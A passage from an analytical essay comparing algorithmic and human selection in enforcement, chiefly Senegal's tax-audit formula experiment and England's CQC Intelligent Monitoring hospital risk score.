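less. The two figures are probably the same gap, and the first abstracts seem to have measured it from the wrong side.

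The older drafts are easier to reconcile with the final paper than they look. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021) and the 2022 draft both compared evasion rates, meaning evasion relative to firm size. The firms inspectors chose were 50% to 80% larger than those the formula chose. At equal rates, the formula's audits would therefore detect 33% to 44% less money, close to the final paper's 47%.

The researchers also called the results in the 2022 draft preliminary, because they had only part of the outcome data. They planned to add audit results digitised by hand, and the replication files include audit records dated as late as May 2022. More complete data therefore probably explain some of the change, but they may not explain all of it. Two years later, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Brockmeyer, 2024) still reported similar amounts, although it is a seminar abstract and may have been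 written earlier than its date suggests.

### Audits not carried out and evasion not found

A list can do badly because nobody acts on it or because the firms on it owe little. The two add up in a simple way:

$$\text{evasion per assigned audit} = \text{share carried out} \times \text{evasion per audit carried out}$$

The final paper's abstract doesn't specify whether its 47% refers to assigned audits or only to ones that took place. The 2022 draft allows a rough breakdown for full audits, which uncover much larger sums than desk audits do. The figures below cover the 2018 to 2020 programmes. The second and third rows come from regressions that adjust for tax office and year.

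| Full audits | Inspectors' choices | Formula's choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share started | 57% | 44% | 0.77 |
| Started audits that found tax owed | About 70% | About 66% | 0.95 |
| Typical sum in the first notice to the firm | – | 32% smaller | 0.68 |
| All three combined | – | – | 0.50 |

On these figures, a full audit assigned by the formula brought in about half as much as one assigned by an inspector. A little over a third of that gap comes from audits that were not started, and most of the rest comes from smaller sums. The difference in sums is very uncertain (95% interval 2% to 52%), and the draft's summary treats the two methods as equal on this measure.

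In Senegal, the formula would still have been well behind the inspectors even if they had started the audits it selected as often as those they chose themselves. The International Growth Centre blog post *Intelligent taxation and AI* therefore goes too far in calling implementation the "main bottleneck" there.

In the 2018 and 2019 programmes, inspectors started 50% of the desk audits they had chosen themselves, 32% of those chosen by the formula and 33% of those chosen at random. This pattern would be expected if inspectors were reacting to the "New methods" label or simply preferred their own cases. However, the gap in start rates almost disappears in the draft's regression, which adds the 2020 programme and adjusts for office. Boston's inspectors also favoured their own choices, although the algorithms' lists were better there.

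Lack of time does not fully explain why inspectors left some of the formula's cases unstarted, because over the three years they started 419 full audits and 2,071 desk audits that had never been on the programme. These added desk audits found tax owed about 13 percentage points less often than the formula's desk audits did. If the formula's unstarted cases were like the ones inspectors did start, auditing them would have found more evaders than the added audits did. The formula's selections were still worse than those inspectors made at the start of the year.

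Among desk audits that inspectors started, those chosen by the formula found tax owed 8 percentage points less often than those the inspectors chose, and randomly chosen audits did so 15 points less often. The formula may therefore have been somewhat better than chance, but the difference between 8 and 15 is within the margin of error. In the 2019 programme alone, the formula did no better than chance: 31% of its audits ended in an adjustment, the same share as for random audits.

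### Cost and corruption

The finding on cost is less settled than the finding on evasion. In the 2019 programme, inspectors spent an average of 19 days on each audit selected by the formula and 41 days on each audit they selected themselves. Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract also describes the formula's audits as faster. An audit that detects 47% less evasion in 53% fewer days detects slightly more per day. The final paper's conclusion that the formula's audits were less cost-effective must therefore depend on other years or a broader measure of cost.

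The short audits saved time, but they may also have contributed to the low yield. Audits might have been shorter because the firms were smaller, or because inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen. The experiment's results can't be used to separate these explanations.

Selecting audits by algorithm could plausibly reduce corruption, because an inspector who decides whom to audit can threaten one firm and spare another. In the study's public registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) warned that discretion makes use of inspectors' private knowledge but "opens the door to discrimination". They later surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited, and planned to measure corruption using taxpayers' reports of bribes and collusion.

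The formula only selected firms for audit, and the same inspectors still carried out the audits, decided what each firm owed and heard its objections. In the office for lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the final bill after a full audit averaged 57% of the first one. Much of that reduction may be legitimate, since firms can produce missing documents, but a bribe would also be worth most at this stage. Firms rated audits selected by the formula less favourably than those selected by inspectors, according to the International Growth Centre.

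### Whether a learned model would have done better

After the experiment, the researchers simulated selecting audits with a machine-learned model, which was a random forest according to the replication files' *README* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). According to the final paper, even this model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

A replacement for the formula would have to detect 89% more than the formula did to match the inspectors. This assumes that inspectors would carry out the audits it selected as readily as those they chose themselves, which a better model would not ensure.

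The simulation is a backtest with selective labels, because inspectors had chosen most of the audits that took place and had skipped about half of the full audits on the programme. The random audits could have corrected for this, but inspectors started only 119 of them. "Moderately" is therefore a reasonable verdict on what a model could have learned from these records, though a model trained on better records might predict more accurately.

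The International Growth Centre reports that, in a simulation in Italy, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with a trained model's choices would raise detected evasion by 38%. This result may differ from Senegal's partly because the model replaced a smaller share of audits. The Italian simulation kept the most productive 90%, while Senegal's formula chose half of the audits regardless of how good the inspectors' choices would have been.

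### Testing the explanations

Bachas and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

The evidence is best for the data. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in third-party records, such as those from customs. The 2022 draft compares full audits of firms with and without such records.

| Formula's full audits compared with inspectors' | No third-party records | Third-party records |
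|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of being started | 17 points lower | 1 point lower |
| Likelihood of finding tax owed, once started | 11 points lower | 10 points higher |

When the formula could check a tax return against outside information, it seems to have selected firms better than the inspectors did, and they acted on its selections about as often as on their own. When it had only the firm's own declarations, it selected poorly and inspectors acted on its selections less often. Third-party records were not assigned at random, and firms that import goods or sell to the state differ from other firms in many ways, so the records may not explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests a simple improvement: use the formula to select among firms with outside records and let inspectors select among the rest.

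Making existing data easier to use did not help, because the information inspectors lacked had never been collected. For some randomly chosen desk audits, inspectors received either a readable summary of the firm's records or a list of its three main risk flags. They became 3.5 percentage points more likely to start the audit but found no more evasion.

The main evidence for expertise is that the firms inspectors chose had risk scores only a little above those of random firms, yet inspectors found tax owed at them more often. This suggests that the inspectors knew something that was not in the formula. But they also knew which cases were their own, so they may have worked harder on them. They may also have chosen cases suited to their skills. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found this kind of matching in environmental enforcement in Peru, where managers gave complex cases to experienced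 analysts. Replacing the managers with an automated system for assigning cases cut timely completion by five points. The Senegalese authority could have separated expertise from effort and matching by having inspectors audit one another's choices without telling them who had made each one.

Complexity is the hardest of the three to test within a single experiment, but another experiment in Dakar helps. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) studied property tax there and found that an algorithm valued buildings more accurately than officials did, largely because the officials knew too little about property values. Senegalese officials are therefore not always more accurate than a formula. But valuing a building is a narrower task than choosing which firms to audit, and it relies on features that a census can record, while a firm that evades tax hides the evidence.

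Results from elsewhere fit this reading, although each has other possible explanations. The International Growth Centre describes a customs algorithm in Paraguay that would raise the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by about 70%. If both figures hold, customs officers would catch roughly a fifth more fraudulent shipments with less than a third as many full inspections. In an Indian state, a model accurately identified "ghost firms" that exist only to issue false invoices, but tax collections did not rise significantly. Auditors lacked the time to follow up, and they could not always prove a violation when the data pointed to a ghost firm.

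It is unclear whether Senegal's tax authority still uses the formula.

### England's hospital score

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals and other care providers in England. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a score it used to help decide which National Health Service trusts to inspect first. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals.

The score drew on about 150 indicators, including death rates, infections, waiting times and surveys of patients and staff. An indicator counted for nothing if it looked normal, one point if it showed a "risk" and two if it showed an "elevated risk". For a trust with $n$ applicable indicators, of which $R$ showed a risk and $E$ an elevated risk, the score was

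$$\text{score} = \frac{R + 2E}{2n}$$

A trust with 100 indicators, six at risk and three at elevated risk, would score 12/200, or 6%. The CQC then sorted trusts into six bands, with band 1 the highest priority for inspection. All indicators had equal weight, so a high death rate could count no more than a poor staff survey result. The CQC could hardly have learned the weights from past inspection results, because it had only just begun the type of inspection that could produce those results.

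Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores of 103 trusts with the ratings (outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate) that large inspection teams later gave them. Selective labels were much less of a problem than in most backtests, because the CQC set out to inspect every hospital trust and used the score mainly to decide the order of inspections.

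| Prediction | False alarms | Missed | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 1–3 will require improvement or be inadequate | 11 | 43 | 54 of 103 (52%) |
| Band 1 will be inadequate | 21 | 7 | 28 of 103 (27%) |

The first prediction was wrong slightly more than half the time. Most of the errors were trusts wrongly classed as low-risk, which an agency would have missed if it had skipped that group.

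The second prediction classified a higher share of trusts correctly, 73%, but predicting that no trust was inadequate would have been right 87% of the time, because only 13 were. Band 1 contained 27 trusts, of which six were inadequate, giving a precision of 22% against a base rate of 13%, and a recall of 46%. Choosing 27 trusts at random would have found three or four of the inadequate ones on average, and six or more about 8% of the time.

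There could still be a weak relationship that a sample of 103 trusts was too small to detect. Griffiths and colleagues also tested the exact scores instead of the bands and found no reliable link with the ratings. They conclude that the CQC could not use the score to set priorities.

The score may not be entirely at fault. Inspectors may notice things on a ward that the indicators don't cover, and the ratings may partly reflect how strict each team was, as citations did in Chicago. The CQC later replaced Intelligent Monitoring with another monitoring tool, CQC Insight.
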